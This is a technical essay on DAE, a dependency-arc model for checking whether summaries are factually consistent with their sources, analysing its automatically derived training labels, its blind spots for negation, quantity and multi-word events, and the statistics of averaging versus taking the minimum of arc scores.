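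The third obstacle depends largely on how the relation is presented. *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation* (Cattan, Roit and colleagues, 2026) presents each relation between an event and a participant as a short question with its answer, such as "Who died? A man". Trained crowd workers judged whether a source supported each pair. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.67 to 0.79 in three settings, compared with 0.35 in an earlier study that had people mark unsupported words. For 27% of the verbs and event nouns, the source supported some relations but not others, which is good evidence that units this small are useful.

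Goyal and Durrett instead derived labels automatically from paraphrases. They took 20,000 sentence pairs from ParaNMT-50M, a large collection of paraphrases made by machine translation. In each pair, one sentence is the source *x* and the other is the gold paraphrase *h*\*, which they assumed was correct. They then used a paraphrase generator to produce ten more paraphrases of *x*, ranked from best (*h*<sub>1</sub>) to worst (*h*<sub>10</sub>).

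Supported examples come mainly from the gold paraphrases. If the whole paraphrase follows from the source, so does every arc in it, including arcs with synonyms or a new word order. Unsupported examples come from the three lowest-ranked versions, on the assumption that these contain factual errors and that their new arcs are where the errors lie. Each arc *a<sub>i</sub>* of a low-ranked version gets its label *y<sub>i</sub>* from a rule with three cases:

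$$y_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_i \text{ occurs in } x \text{ or } h^* \\ \text{no label} & \text{if } a_i \text{ occurs in } h_1 \text{ but not in } x \text{ or } h^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The middle case is a precaution, because a new arc in the best version is quite possibly correct, but not reliably enough to count as a supported example. Goyal and Durrett also trained on the best version, using only the arcs that also occur in the source or the gold paraphrase.

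Suppose the source is "The council closed the old bridge on Tuesday", the gold paraphrase is "On Tuesday the council shut the old bridge", and the generator's best version is "The city closed the old bridge on Tuesday". One of its worst versions is "The city closed the old road on Tuesday". The rule labels the arcs of that last sentence as follows:

| Arc | Where else it occurs | Label |
|---|---|---|
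| closed → Tuesday (time) | The source | 1 |
| closed → city (subject) | Only the best version | None |
| closed → road (object) | Nowhere | 0 |
| road → old (modifier) | Nowhere | 0 |

The procedure produced 100,000 sentence pairs for training. These contained 520,000 labelled arcs, roughly 70% of them supported. Goyal and Durrett checked the labels by labelling the arcs of 100 sentence pairs by hand, and the automatic labels agreed with theirs 82% of the time. They considered this high quality, though nearly one label in five was doubtful.

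Arcs that the rule wrongly marked as unsupported often involved a synonym, or a pronoun that had replaced a name when the sentence was reordered. Those it wrongly marked as supported usually appeared word for word in the source, but in a different context.

Training on paraphrases also gives the model a narrower standard of support than entailment. Describing John Howard as the Australian prime minister entails that he is "a political representative of Australia", but few people would paraphrase the first description as the second. Such generalisations are therefore rare among the supported examples. Goyal and Durrett argue that this suits summarisation, where the output should stay close to the source, though it could also lead the model to reject a harmless generalisation.

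### How well the model labels arcs

On arcs held out from training, always answering "supported" had an accuracy of 72.7%. Exact matching reached 74.2%; it accepts an arc only if the source has one with the same head, child and label. DAE reached 86.9% with BERT and 88.4% with ELECTRA.

The labelling rule explains why exact matching gains so little. An arc that occurs in the source always gets the label 1, so exact matching errs only when it rejects a reworded arc that the rule counts as supported. DAE's 14-point lead therefore comes from recognising rewordings.

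The test therefore contains no arc that occurs in the source and has the label 0, so the 88.4% does not show whether DAE detects a familiar arc in the wrong context. Moreover, it measures agreement with automatic labels, which matched the manual ones only 82% of the time.

Results on human labels for similar units are lower. Cattan and colleagues tested models on their question–answer pairs, and GPT-4o, a far larger model, had a balanced accuracy of 75.7% to 82.4%. The data and the measure differ from those for DAE, but the figures suggest that small units can still be hard to judge.

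Goyal and Durrett also compared their training data with simpler alternatives, using three further kinds of example:

- **Word swaps.** Two words of the same part of speech change places at random. Unchanged arcs count as supported and changed ones as unsupported.
- **Synonyms.** The output is a paraphrase with nearly the same structure and a few different words. Every arc counts as supported.
- **Invented content.** The source is a sentence with a run of words removed, and the output is the full sentence. The extra arcs count as unsupported. Other examples pair a sentence with a different one that shares many of its words, and there every arc counts as unsupported.

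These are the accuracies for ELECTRA, with a row for each set of training data and a column for each test:

| Training data | Word swaps | Automatic labels | Synonyms | Invented content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word swaps | 98.5% | 71.6% | 29.6% | 80.0% |
| Automatic labels | 90.2% | 88.4% | 82.9% | 74.8% |
| Automatic labels, synonyms | 90.5% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 73.9% |
| Automatic labels, synonyms, invented content | 92.4% | 87.8% | 96.9% | 97.6% |

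The model trained on word swaps is nearly perfect on word-swap errors, but it rejects about 70% of the supported synonym arcs, apparently because it has learned to treat any change as a mistake. Training on generated paraphrases generalizes much better, even to word swaps.

Every arc in the last test is unsupported, so its figures are detection rates. The model with automatic labels and synonyms, which Goyal and Durrett used in their later experiments, accepted 26.1% of these arcs. Adding examples of invented content almost removed this weakness, but only on a test built the same way as those examples.

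In 2021, Goyal and Durrett found that the mistakes in their automatically labelled data differed substantially from those of actual summarisers, so they retrained the model on human labels.

Chen, Liu and Qiu (2021), in *Are Factuality Checkers Reliable?*, tested the 2020 model, DAE, on altered sentences. In one test they replaced a verb or adjective with its opposite, so that a show due to "commence" was due to "end". Across six collections of sentences, DAE caught only 8% to 35% of these errors. An NLI model that used the same encoder but judged the whole sentence caught 20% to 46%, so antonyms were hard for both.

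These verdicts are on whole sentences, and an average can hide one low arc score. That is unlikely to be the full explanation when the altered word is a verb. If "closed" becomes "opened", the arcs to the council, the bridge and Tuesday all change, and low scores for all three would pull the average down. DAE must therefore have given many altered arcs high scores. Its training may have contributed, because the synonym examples teach the model to accept a new word in the same grammatical position, and an antonym also puts a new word there.

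### What an arc cannot carry

Some errors are hard to detect because the arc does not contain the information that would reveal them. Goyal and Durrett give negation and quantity as examples. Universal Dependencies, a widely used scheme for naming grammatical relations, has a *neg* label that links a negation word to the word it modifies, as in the arc from "drive" to "n't" in "Bill doesn't drive". DAE does not exclude this label, but the arc from "drive" to "Bill" looks the same with or without the negation.

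DAE scores only arcs in the output, so it can score an added "not" directly but has no arc for a dropped one. Suppose the source is "The council has closed the bridge" and the output is "The council has not closed the bridge". The output has a new arc, from "closed" to "not", which the model can give a low score. If instead the source contains "not" and the output drops it, DAE scores only the arcs from "closed" to "council" and from "closed" to "bridge", and both also occur in the source.

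DAE also loses some information about quantity. It scores the arc for a number, such as "seven" in "seven games", but leaves out the arcs for determiners such as "some", "all" and "every". If "cracks in some piers" becomes "cracks in all piers" in the output, the arcs that DAE scores are the same.

The same happens to "will" and "may", which are auxiliaries. *FactGraph* (Ribeiro, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an article reporting that Donald Trump had considered firing the special counsel Robert Mueller, and a summary in which Trump says he will fire Mueller. The arc from "said" to "fire" could still reveal the error, because the article reports no such statement. If the summary were "Trump will fire Mueller", the remaining arcs would only link the firing to Trump and to Mueller, and neither would show whether Trump had considered the firing or decided on it.

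DAE scores only the arcs in the output, so it does not penalize omissions. In Goyal and Durrett's example, the source is "In the morning, he goes jogging" and the output is "In the morning". This output would score highly although it leaves out the main point.

For factual consistency this is mostly an advantage, since a summary has to omit things. When Chen and colleagues deleted clauses and prepositional phrases from sentences, DAE's accuracy fell by less than three points on one collection and rose on the other five. However, they assumed that such deletions leave a sentence consistent. Cutting the condition from "The council will close the bridge if engineers find cracks" falsely presents the closure as certain, even though each remaining arc is true.

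A further limit comes from the fact that an arc joins two words, while an event can involve more. Suppose the source is "The council closed the old bridge on Tuesday and closed the tunnel on Friday", and the output is "The council closed the old bridge on Friday". The output is wrong, but each of its arcs has an exact match in the source:

| Arc in the output | The pair considered alone | The pair as part of the bridge's closure |
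|---|---|---|
| closed → council (subject) | Supported | Supported |
| closed → bridge (object) | Supported | Supported |
| bridge → old (modifier) | Supported | Supported |
| closed → Friday (time) | Supported, since the council did close something on Friday | Unsupported, since the bridge closed on Tuesday |

A logical notation that treats each event as a separate thing makes the gap exact. The output asserts that a single event *e* has both the bridge as its object and Friday as its time:

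$$\exists e\,[\text{closing}(e) \land \text{object}(e, \text{bridge}) \land \text{time}(e, \text{Friday})]$$

The two pairs, considered separately, establish only that there was a closing of the bridge and that there was a closing on Friday:

$$\exists e_1\,[\text{closing}(e_1) \land \text{object}(e_1, \text{bridge})] \;\land\; \exists e_2\,[\text{closing}(e_2) \land \text{time}(e_2, \text{Friday})]$$

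The second formula does not entail the first, because *e*<sub>1</sub> and *e*<sub>2</sub> can be different events.

Relations between events pose a similar problem. Cattan and colleagues point out that their question–answer pairs are the same for "John missed the train and arrived late" and "John arrived late and missed the train", although the second reverses cause and consequence. A dependency parse shows which verb comes first, but the label for "and" does not express that one event caused the other. Arcs also connect only words within the same sentence, so they cannot represent a causal link between two sentences.

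### What the encoder can recover

These limits concern the arc as a unit, but the model also uses information from outside the arc. Ribeiro and colleagues object that DAE treats relations as isolated units. DAE does label each arc without direct influence from the labels of other arcs, but it bases each label on vectors for the head and the child that depend on every word of both texts.

In the example with the tunnel, the vector for "closed" in the output can reflect both "bridge" and "Friday". The definition also assumes that events in the output correspond to events in the source. If the output's "closed" refers to the bridge's closure, the arc to "Friday" is unsupported; if it refers to the tunnel's, the arc to "bridge" is unsupported. A judge that ties "closed" to one event finds an error either way, and the architecture allows DAE to learn to do this. Goyal and Durrett rely on the same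 possibility for negation, since the encoder has access to a "not" in the source even when the output has no arc for it.

The training labels work against this. If the paraphrase generator had produced the sentence about the bridge and Friday, the labelling rule would have marked all four arcs as supported, because they all occur in the source. It would have done the same for the sentence missing "not". In tests on paraphrases, Goyal and Durrett found that the model was biased towards accepting arcs that also occur in the source. But they also show examples in which it correctly gives low scores to arcs that link a verb to the wrong subject or object, so it does more than match words.

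For a broader test, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2022, *BUMP*) had crowd workers add one error to each of several hundred summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles, then checked whether each metric scored the altered version lower than the original. When the workers were told which type of error to add, DAE scored the altered version lower in 87.9% of the pairs. For errors in what a pronoun or other reference refers to, the rate was 86.7%. An arc from a verb to "he" does not identify the man, so the encoder could be supplying the missing context. But BLEU, which only counts word sequences shared with the article, also scored 86.7% on these pairs, so the changed wording alone may have revealed many of the errors.

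DAE did worse when other workers could make any error they liked, and its overall rate was 75.5%. For wrong subjects and objects made from information in the article, the rate fell from 88.3% to 64.3%, though the second figure comes from only 28 pairs. Like Chen and colleagues' results, these are based on scores for whole summaries, so they depend on how the arc scores are pooled as well as on the arc scores themselves.

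Ribeiro and colleagues tried to supply the missing context with a different structure. Their system, FactGraph, converts the source and the summary into graphs of concepts and relations, which depend less on grammar and wording than dependency parses do. One version scores each link in the summary's graph, much as DAE scores arcs. On XSum summaries with human labels, it had a balanced accuracy of 81.1%, compared with 78.7% for the retrained DAE.

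One of their examples shows where such graphs can help. An article about a missing woman reports that a detective was keen to speak to anyone who remembered her. The summary says that police are appealing for help in tracing her. DAE rejected this claim, while FactGraph accepted it. Both systems caught an invented "six years" in the same summary.

However, the graphs helped when added to the text but were a poor substitute for it. In a test of the version that judges whole sentences, FactGraph had a balanced accuracy of 77.7% with the graphs alone, 88.4% with the text alone and 91.2% with both. The graphs also leave out verb tense, so FactGraph, like DAE, depends on the encoder's representation of the full text for part of the meaning.

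## Averaging the arc scores

DAE combines the scores of a sentence's arcs by taking their mean. If the sentence has *n* scored arcs, and *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>*n*</sub> are the probabilities that the source entails each of them, the score of the sentence is

$$\text{score} = \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \cdots + p_n}{n}$$

If every arc score were exactly 0 or 1, the average would be the share of arcs that the source supports. With values in between, it is the expected share, provided the probabilities are accurate. Under the conjunctive rule, an output is consistent only if the share is 100%, so an output with 19 of 20 arcs supported (95%) is inconsistent.

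The mismatch is older than DAE. Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, had crowd workers label each sentence of a summary, and counted the summary as incorrect if any sentence was. But to score a summary automatically, they took the highest entailment probability for each sentence and averaged over the sentences, as SummaC-ZS later did. They say they averaged because the source should entail every sentence. That justifies checking every sentence, but it favours a stricter rule than the mean, which can stay high when one sentence fails.

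### How one error fades as the output grows

Suppose an output has *n* arcs. The source supports all but one, and each supported arc scores *c*. The wrong arc scores *w*. The mean is then

$$\frac{(n-1)c + w}{n} = c - \frac{c-w}{n}$$

The error lowers the score by (*c* − *w*)/*n*, so doubling the number of arcs halves the penalty. With *c* = 0.95 and *w* = 0.05, the judge is nearly certain about every arc and right each time, yet the mean behaves like this:

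| Number of arcs | Mean with one wrong arc | Drop below 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.905 | 0.045 |
| 30 | 0.92 | 0.03 |

A short news summary would fall roughly in the last row. The summaries that Falke and colleagues studied averaged 54 to 72 words, depending on the system. The eight-word bridge sentence has four scored arcs, and at that rate a 60-word summary would have about 30.

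The same arithmetic applies to any unit, including the summary sentences whose scores SummaC-ZS averages.

With *k* wrong arcs instead of one, the mean is *c* − *k*(*c* − *w*)/*n*. It falls below a threshold *t* only if

$$\frac{k}{n} > \frac{c-t}{c-w}$$

With a threshold of 0.5 and the same values of *c* and *w*, the right-hand side is 0.5, so the method rejects the output only if more than half of the arcs are wrong. A threshold of 0.9 lowers that limit to one arc in 18. This catches a single error in most sentences, but it also rejects every correct output whose arc scores average below 0.9.

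Averaging partly cancels random errors in the arc scores, but as the number of arcs *n* grows, this noise shrinks more slowly than the effect of a real error. If each arc score has an independent random error with standard deviation σ, the mean has a standard deviation of σ/√*n*, while the penalty for one wrong arc shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. With σ = 0.15 and 5 arcs, the penalty of 0.18 is well above the noise of 0.07. With 20 arcs, the penalty is 0.045 and the noise is 0.034, and with 80 arcs the penalty (0.011) is smaller than the noise (0.017). Assuming independence is also generous, because a heavily reworded sentence may get lowish scores on many arcs at once, and errors in the same direction do not cancel.

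### When the mean prefers the wrong output

Two invented outputs, each with ten arcs, show the consequence. Output A stays close to the source's wording but gets one relation wrong. Output B is correct but reworded, and the judge gives most of its arcs slightly reduced scores and a lower score to one arc that contains a synonym.

| | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| True label | Inconsistent | Consistent |
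| Nine of the arcs | 0.95 each | 0.85 each |
| The tenth arc | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Sum of the scores | 8.60 | 8.05 |
| Mean | 0.86 | 0.805 |

The mean is higher for A, the inconsistent output. B scores 0.35 higher than A on the tenth arc but 0.10 lower on each of the other nine, a total of 0.90. Slight doubts about many supported arcs thus outweigh near-certainty that one arc is wrong. No threshold on the mean can fix this, because any threshold that accepts B also accepts A.

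The judge gave the wrong arc by far the lowest of the 20 scores, so its scoring is hardly at fault. An output like A needs only seven arcs to average higher than a correct output with a mean of 0.805, so the result doesn't depend on an unusually long output.

Goyal and Durrett report that DAE is better at detecting invented content and swapped subjects or objects than at judging synonyms, and they warn that it may not suit settings where outputs differ in how they reword the source. In one of their paraphrases, "changes" correctly replaces "variations", but the model did not classify the replacement as valid. It did score that arc higher than one in which "latter" had wrongly replaced the same word. So the model can correctly rank two attempts at the same rewording even when its scores are too low, but it can wrongly favour a near-copy over a reworded output.

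### Correct padding and errors that touch several arcs

Since the mean depends on the supported arcs as much as on the wrong one, a writer can raise the score without fixing anything. Adding *m* arcs with an average score of *f* to an output with *n* arcs and a mean of μ changes the mean by

$$\frac{m(f-\mu)}{n+m}$$

This is positive whenever *f* is greater than μ, so the additions don't have to score especially well, just better than the output did before.

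In the invented scores, the four arcs of "Engineers closed the old bridge on Tuesday" had a mean of 0.75, and the correct sentence, "The council shut the old bridge on Tuesday", had a mean of 0.80, so the mean ranked the two correctly. Suppose the faulty sentence continues with "after finding cracks in two piers", which is true according to the source. This adds four arcs: from "closed" to "finding", from "finding" to "cracks", from "cracks" to "piers" and from "piers" to "two". If each scores 0.96, the mean rises to 0.855. The faulty sentence now has a higher mean than the correct one, although it still has the wrong people closing the bridge.

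*Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) raises a similar concern about factuality metrics in general. If someone can reliably raise a score by inserting phrases with no factual content, such as "the document discusses", the metric is a doubtful basis for ranking models on a leaderboard. With DAE, copying a clause from the source would be the safer way to pad a summary, because the model tends to accept arcs that the source also contains.

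The mean also gives an error as much weight as the number of arcs it touches. Suppose a medical note states: "The patient with the benign tumour drove to the clinic on Monday." The sentence has five scored arcs:

- drove → patient
- patient → tumour
- tumour → benign
- drove → clinic
- drove → Monday

An output that changes "benign" to "malignant" gets one arc wrong. With the usual scores of 0.95 for a correct arc and 0.05 for a wrong one, its mean is 0.77. An output that changes "drove" to "walked" gets three arcs wrong, and its mean is 0.41. Most readers would consider the first error far worse.

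Grammar determines these weights, because a verb usually has several dependents and an adjective often has none. The difference matters when someone uses the mean to measure how bad an output is. It would not matter under the conjunctive rule, since either error is enough to make the output inconsistent. Some errors, such as "will" in place of "may", have almost no weight because DAE does not score the arcs of auxiliaries.

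### Choosing between two sentences

Goyal and Durrett mainly used the mean for reranking, in which a system generates several candidate outputs and keeps the highest-scoring one. Falke and colleagues had shown that averaged scores can help. They took 107 news articles for which a summariser had produced at least one correct and one incorrect summary among five candidates. The summariser's top-ranked summary was incorrect for 42.1% of the articles. Reranking by the average entailment probability from a BERT model lowered this to 28.0%, though a perfect ranking would have reached zero. On a separate set of test summaries, reranking with a weaker entailment model raised the share of incorrect ones from 26% to 29%.

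Falke and colleagues used the same labelled data to build 373 pairs of summary sentences, each with one correct and one incorrect sentence. DAE's best-known result is on these pairs.

| Method | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| QAGS (questions and answers) | 72.1% |
| BERT, trained on MNLI | 72.3% |
| Share of arcs that also occur in the source | 74.8% |
| RoBERTa, trained on MNLI | 78.3% |
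| ELECTRA, trained on MNLI | 82.0% |
| DAE, with ELECTRA | 83.6% |
| People | 83.9% |

DAE gets about six more pairs right than the best entailment model and about one fewer than people. The human figure comes from crowd workers, so it is not an upper limit.

The method in the third row also uses mean pooling, scoring each arc 1 if it has an exact match in the source and 0 if it doesn't. It doesn't assess meaning beyond the parse, yet it beats QAGS and BERT. Many of the incorrect sentences evidently link words that are not linked in the source sentence, and for those pairs even a crude average ranks the correct sentence higher.

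A footnote further weakens the comparison with the entailment model. Goyal and Durrett tracked both models through training. The entailment model's accuracy on MNLI rose steadily, while its accuracy on the summary pairs fluctuated. At its best, it ordered more pairs correctly than DAE did at any point. But they chose which version to test by its MNLI accuracy, and a different version scored highest on MNLI.

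They infer that general entailment is a different problem from factual consistency. The swings support this, since improvement on one task did not reliably help with the other. But the swings also mean that a user with some labelled summary pairs could have picked an entailment model that beat DAE. DAE's advantage was stability, since its accuracy on arcs better predicted its accuracy on summaries.

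Goyal and Durrett generated ten paraphrases for each of 100 sentences, labelled them by hand, and drew one correct and one incorrect paraphrase per sentence. DAE and the ELECTRA entailment model tied, each ordering 79.0% of these pairs correctly. The same generator had produced DAE's training data, and they suspect that DAE had therefore learned to give low scores to new arcs from this generator, including correct ones. Correct but reworded paraphrases would then be in the same position as output B.

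Goyal and Durrett also compared arc and sentence models trained on similar amounts of data. For the paraphrase data, they trained a sentence-level model with gold paraphrases and sentences paired with themselves as positive examples, and the generator's three worst paraphrases as negative examples. For MNLI, they trained a sentence-level model on 42,000 of the original examples. They trained the arc model on 42,000 examples made by paraphrasing 10,000 MNLI sentences and labelling the arcs automatically.

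| Training data | What the model judges | Summary pairs | Paraphrase pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | Whole sentence | 73.9% | 58.0% |
| Paraphrases | Arcs, then the mean | 83.6% | 79.0% |
| MNLI | Whole sentence | 68.8% | 64.0% |
| MNLI | Arcs, then the mean | 78.5% | 79.0% |

Gaps of 10 to 21 points are too large to be due to chance, but it is less clear that they come from judging arcs, since the labels also differ. In the paraphrase data, the sentence-level model had to treat every low-ranked version as entirely wrong, so it may have learned to tell machine-made paraphrases from gold ones. The arc model's labels marked the shared parts of those same versions as correct. In the MNLI comparison, only the arc model was trained on generated text, which resembles what it later had to judge. The results do show that arc labels made good use of limited data, but they provide little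 evidence about the mean itself, because both arc models used it.

### Why a good ranking may give no usable threshold

The pairs favour averaging because both sentences in a pair have the same source and cover the same content, so they often have similar numbers of arcs and similar amounts of rewording. If the supported arcs in both score about *c*, the correct sentence has a mean of *c* and the incorrect one has *c* − (*c* − *w*)/*n*. The difference may be tiny, but it has the right sign for any *n*, which is enough to rank the pair correctly.

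A threshold has to work across sources, where both *c* and *n* vary. Suppose one pair consists of long, nearly copied sentences (*c* = 0.95, *n* = 20) and another of short, reworded ones (*c* = 0.80, *n* = 5), with *w* = 0.05 in both:

| | Mean of the correct sentence | Mean of the incorrect sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Long near-copies | 0.95 | 0.905 |
| Short rewordings | 0.80 | 0.65 |

The mean orders both pairs correctly, so its reranking accuracy is 100%. But the incorrect long sentence scores higher than the correct short one. A threshold of 0.7 accepts that incorrect sentence, and a threshold of 0.92 rejects the correct short one. Balanced accuracy is 75% at either threshold, and no other threshold does better.

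Scores for whole sentences can have the same weakness. In one of Falke and colleagues' examples, a home built for Malcolm Fraser and his wife has opened for inspection, according to the source. The incorrect summary sentence is "the home was built for inspection". BERT gave the correct sentence 99% and the incorrect one 96%. This counts as a success in the ranking test, but a user with any ordinary threshold would accept both sentences.

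The SummaC benchmark of labelled summaries does require a threshold, and DAE's balanced accuracy there was 64.2%. Laban and colleagues ran it with the default model and settings that its makers had released, but they do not state how those settings pooled the arc scores. The mean is the likely rule, since Goyal and Durrett used it in their own experiments. The results for the six test sets were uneven:

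| Test set | Balanced accuracy | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| CoGenSumm | 63.4% | 67.8% |
| XSumFaith | 50.8% | 41.3% |
| Polytope | 62.8% | 64.1% |
| FactCC | 75.9% | 82.7% |
| SummEval | 70.3% | 77.4% |
| FRANK | 61.7% | 64.3% |
| Average | 64.2% | 66.3% |

CoGenSumm is the most useful comparison because its labels come from the same study by Falke and colleagues that produced the 373 pairs. DAE put 83.6% of those pairs in the right order. Its ROC-AUC on CoGenSumm was only 67.8%, which is how often it scored a random consistent summary higher than a random inconsistent one. A badly chosen threshold cannot explain this drop, because ROC-AUC doesn't use one. The scores themselves are hard to compare from one source to another.

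Pooling is probably not the only cause. Each of the 373 pairs compares one sentence with another, whereas the benchmark compares summaries with whole articles, which average 33 sentences in the FactCC test set. SummaC-ZS also averages its scores, over sentences instead of arcs, and it reached 72.1%, so averaging better unit scores can evidently produce a better result than DAE's.

XSumFaith, which contains the XSum summaries that Maynez and colleagues labelled, shows most clearly that dilution is only part of the problem. DAE's ROC-AUC of 41.3% means that inconsistent summaries tended to score *higher* than consistent ones. Dilution alone cannot cause this, because it moves an inconsistent output's score up towards *c* but never past it. These summaries are also single sentences, so they have fewer arcs to dilute an error than the summaries in most of the other datasets. DAE had its best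 result on FactCC's test set, which also consists of single sentences. The main difference is that FactCC's sentences stay close to the wording of the article, while XSum's reword it heavily and often add details. DAE has trouble with both rewording and added details. It is unreliable on synonyms and, in Goyal and Durrett's own test, accepted about a quarter of the arcs with invented content.

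## Taking the lowest arc score

The obvious alternative to the mean is the lowest score, since a single unsupported arc is enough to make an output inconsistent:

$$\text{score} = \min(p_1, p_2, \ldots, p_n)$$

Taking the lowest arc score removes dilution. If every supported arc scores 0.95 and the wrong one 0.05, the output scores 0.05 whether it has five arcs or fifty. Goyal and Durrett tried this min pooling but averaged instead, reporting in a footnote that it was "very unstable". They published no figures on the instability and did not explain it, so the explanation that follows is an inference about what they probably saw.

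The minimum depends on a single arc. In a sentence with 20 arcs, changing one score from 0.95 to 0.05 lowers the mean by 0.045 but can lower the minimum by as much as 0.90. As a model trains, the scores of a few arcs may change a lot even when its overall accuracy hardly changes.

Such jumps matter even when the task is only to choose between two sentences, which was DAE's main test. Suppose a correct and an incorrect sentence have ten arcs each and share nine of them. The model wrongly scores one shared arc 0.04 in the correct sentence and 0.05 in the incorrect one. It scores the truly wrong arc 0.10 and all other arcs 0.95. The minimum is then 0.04 for the correct sentence and 0.05 for the incorrect one, so the incorrect sentence ranks higher. The mean ranks the correct sentence higher, at 0.859 against 0.775, because the shared mistake lowers both means almost equally.

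### How false alarms accumulate

For a yes-or-no verdict, the effect of misjudged arcs has a simple formula. Let *a* be the chance that a supported arc scores below the threshold. Min pooling accepts a correct output only if all *n* of its arcs pass. If the errors are independent, this happens with probability (1 − *a*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the false alarm rate for correct outputs is

$$1-(1-a)^n$$

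With *a* = 5%, the rate is 23% for 5 arcs, 40% for 10 and 64% for 20. A judge that is right about 19 of every 20 supported arcs would thus reject nearly two-thirds of the correct outputs with 20 arcs. To keep the false alarm rate at 5% for these outputs, (1 − *a*)<sup>20</sup> must equal 0.95, so *a* must be about 0.26%, or one mistake in about 390 supported arcs.

The other half of the calculation concerns inconsistent outputs. Suppose exactly one arc is wrong and the judge catches it with probability *d*. Min pooling accepts the output only if the judge misses that arc and also passes the other *n* − 1, so it rejects the output with probability

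$$1-(1-d)(1-a)^{n-1}$$

Balanced accuracy then simplifies to

$$\text{BAcc} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{(d-a)(1-a)^{n-1}}{2}$$

The first term is what guessing achieves. The second is the method's advantage over guessing, and each additional arc multiplies it by 1 − *a*. With *a* = 5% and *d* = 80%, the advantage halves about every 14 arcs:

| Number of arcs | Correct outputs rejected | Inconsistent outputs rejected | Balanced accuracy |
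|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 84% | 80.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 87% | 73.6% |
| 20 | 64% | 92% | 64.2% |
| 30 | 79% | 95% | 58.5% |

The third column rises with length even though the judge catches the wrong arc 80% of the time in every row. At 20 arcs, the other 12 percentage points come from outputs that the method rejects only because it misjudged a supported arc. These outputs do contain an error, but it isn't in the words the method flagged.

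These error rates are close to DAE's own. The ELECTRA version had an accuracy of 88.4% and an F1 score of 92.1% on held-out arcs, 72.7% of which were labeled "supported". (F1 combines the share of accepted arcs that are supported with the share of supported arcs that are accepted.) These figures imply that the model rejected about 7% of supported arcs and caught about 76% of unsupported ones. On the synonym test, the version that Goyal and Durrett used in their later experiments rejected 4% of supported arcs. The automatic labels were often doubtful, so all these rates are approximate. If *a* were 7%, min pooling would reject 77% of correct sentences with 20 arcs.

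### Errors that come in clusters

The formulas assume that each arc fails independently, which is unlikely for DAE. Arcs that share a word also share the vector for that word. In "The council shut the old bridge on Tuesday", the arcs to "council", "bridge" and "Tuesday" all start from "shut". If the encoder fails to connect "shut" with "closed" in the source, DAE may give all three arcs low scores. The encoder also processes the two texts together, so heavy rewording in one place can affect the vectors for words elsewhere.

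When errors cluster like this, the same number of misjudged arcs falls into fewer outputs, so the false alarm rate drops. In an extreme case, the 20 arcs of an output form five groups of four, and the arcs in each group always pass or fail together. The output then has only five independent chances to fail, so with *a* = 5% the false alarm rate is 23% instead of 64%. In a milder case, half the outputs stay close to the source (*a* = 1%) and half reword it heavily (*a* = 9%). The average *a* is still 5%, but with 20 arcs per output the false alarm rate is 18% for the close outputs and 85% for the reworded ones, or 52% overall.

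Clustering therefore makes min pooling less bad than the independence formula suggests, but it makes the mean worse, because the mean relies on errors in different arcs cancelling out.

It also makes the remaining false alarms less random. In the milder case, more than four-fifths of them fall on outputs that reword the source heavily. Someone comparing two summarisers could not remove this bias by testing more summaries, because the one that paraphrases would keep scoring lower than the one that copies.

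### Thresholds that depend on length

If long outputs have more chances to fail by accident, a lower threshold for long outputs can compensate. Lowering the threshold reduces *a*, since fewer supported arcs fall below it, but it also reduces *d*, since more wrong arcs pass. The balanced accuracy formula shows which effect matters more at each length. Here are two thresholds with invented error rates:

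| Threshold | *a* | *d* | 5 arcs | 10 arcs | 20 arcs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 5% | 80% | 80.5% | 73.6% | 64.2% |
| Lower | 1% | 60% | 78.3% | 76.9% | 74.4% |

The higher threshold is better for 5 arcs, and the lower one is better for 10 or 20. On a test set where half the outputs have 5 arcs and half have 20, with as many consistent as inconsistent outputs at each length, using the higher threshold for every output would give a balanced accuracy of 72.3%, and using the lower one would give 76.4%. Choosing the better threshold for each length would give 77.5%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from lowering the threshold for every output, and adapting it to length adds only about one point.

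Another option is to fix the false alarm rate for whole outputs at some level α and set the threshold for each length so that

$$a = 1-(1-\alpha)^{1/n}$$

Statisticians use the same correction when they run many tests at once. For α = 5%, it allows false alarms on about 1% of supported arcs in a 5-arc output and 0.26% in a 20-arc output. Finding the threshold for the 0.26% rate takes a lot of reliably labelled data, because only about ten in 4,000 supported arcs would score below it. DAE's automatic labels are too unreliable for this.

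### A correct output that resembles a wrong one

The previous section's two invented outputs, A and B, are a favorable case for min pooling. Output A has one wrong arc among ten, while output B is correct but reworded. Min pooling correctly ranks B above A, whereas the mean ranks A higher. A third output, C, is also correct, and the judge gives nine of its arcs 0.95 but mistakenly gives the tenth 0.03.

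| | Output A | Output B | Output C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True label | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Nine of the arcs | 0.95 each | 0.85 each | 0.95 each |
| The tenth arc | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Mean | 0.86 | 0.805 | 0.858 |
| Minimum | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.03 |

Both rules put C slightly below A. A rule is symmetric if it uses only the list of scores and ignores which arc each score belongs to. No symmetric rule can score C above A if raising an arc score never lowers the result, because when each output's scores are sorted, A's are at least as high as C's in every position. This includes compromises such as the geometric mean or a soft minimum. If the judge had given both odd arcs 0.05, every symmetric rule would have scored the two outputs the same.

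The ten arc scores alone cannot distinguish A from C. A better judge would not have scored C's tenth arc 0.03. Without one, the method could take into account which arc scored low. DAE is less reliable on synonyms than on swapped subjects and objects, so a low score is weaker evidence of an error if the arc only has a new word in a familiar position.

A second judge can also add information. Suppose two judges each reject 5% of supported arcs and 80% of wrong ones, and the method flags an arc only if both reject it. If their errors are independent, the method flags 0.05² = 0.25% of supported arcs and 0.8² = 64% of wrong ones. Balanced accuracy at 20 arcs would rise from 64.2% to 80.4%, nearly the same as with one judge at 5 arcs.

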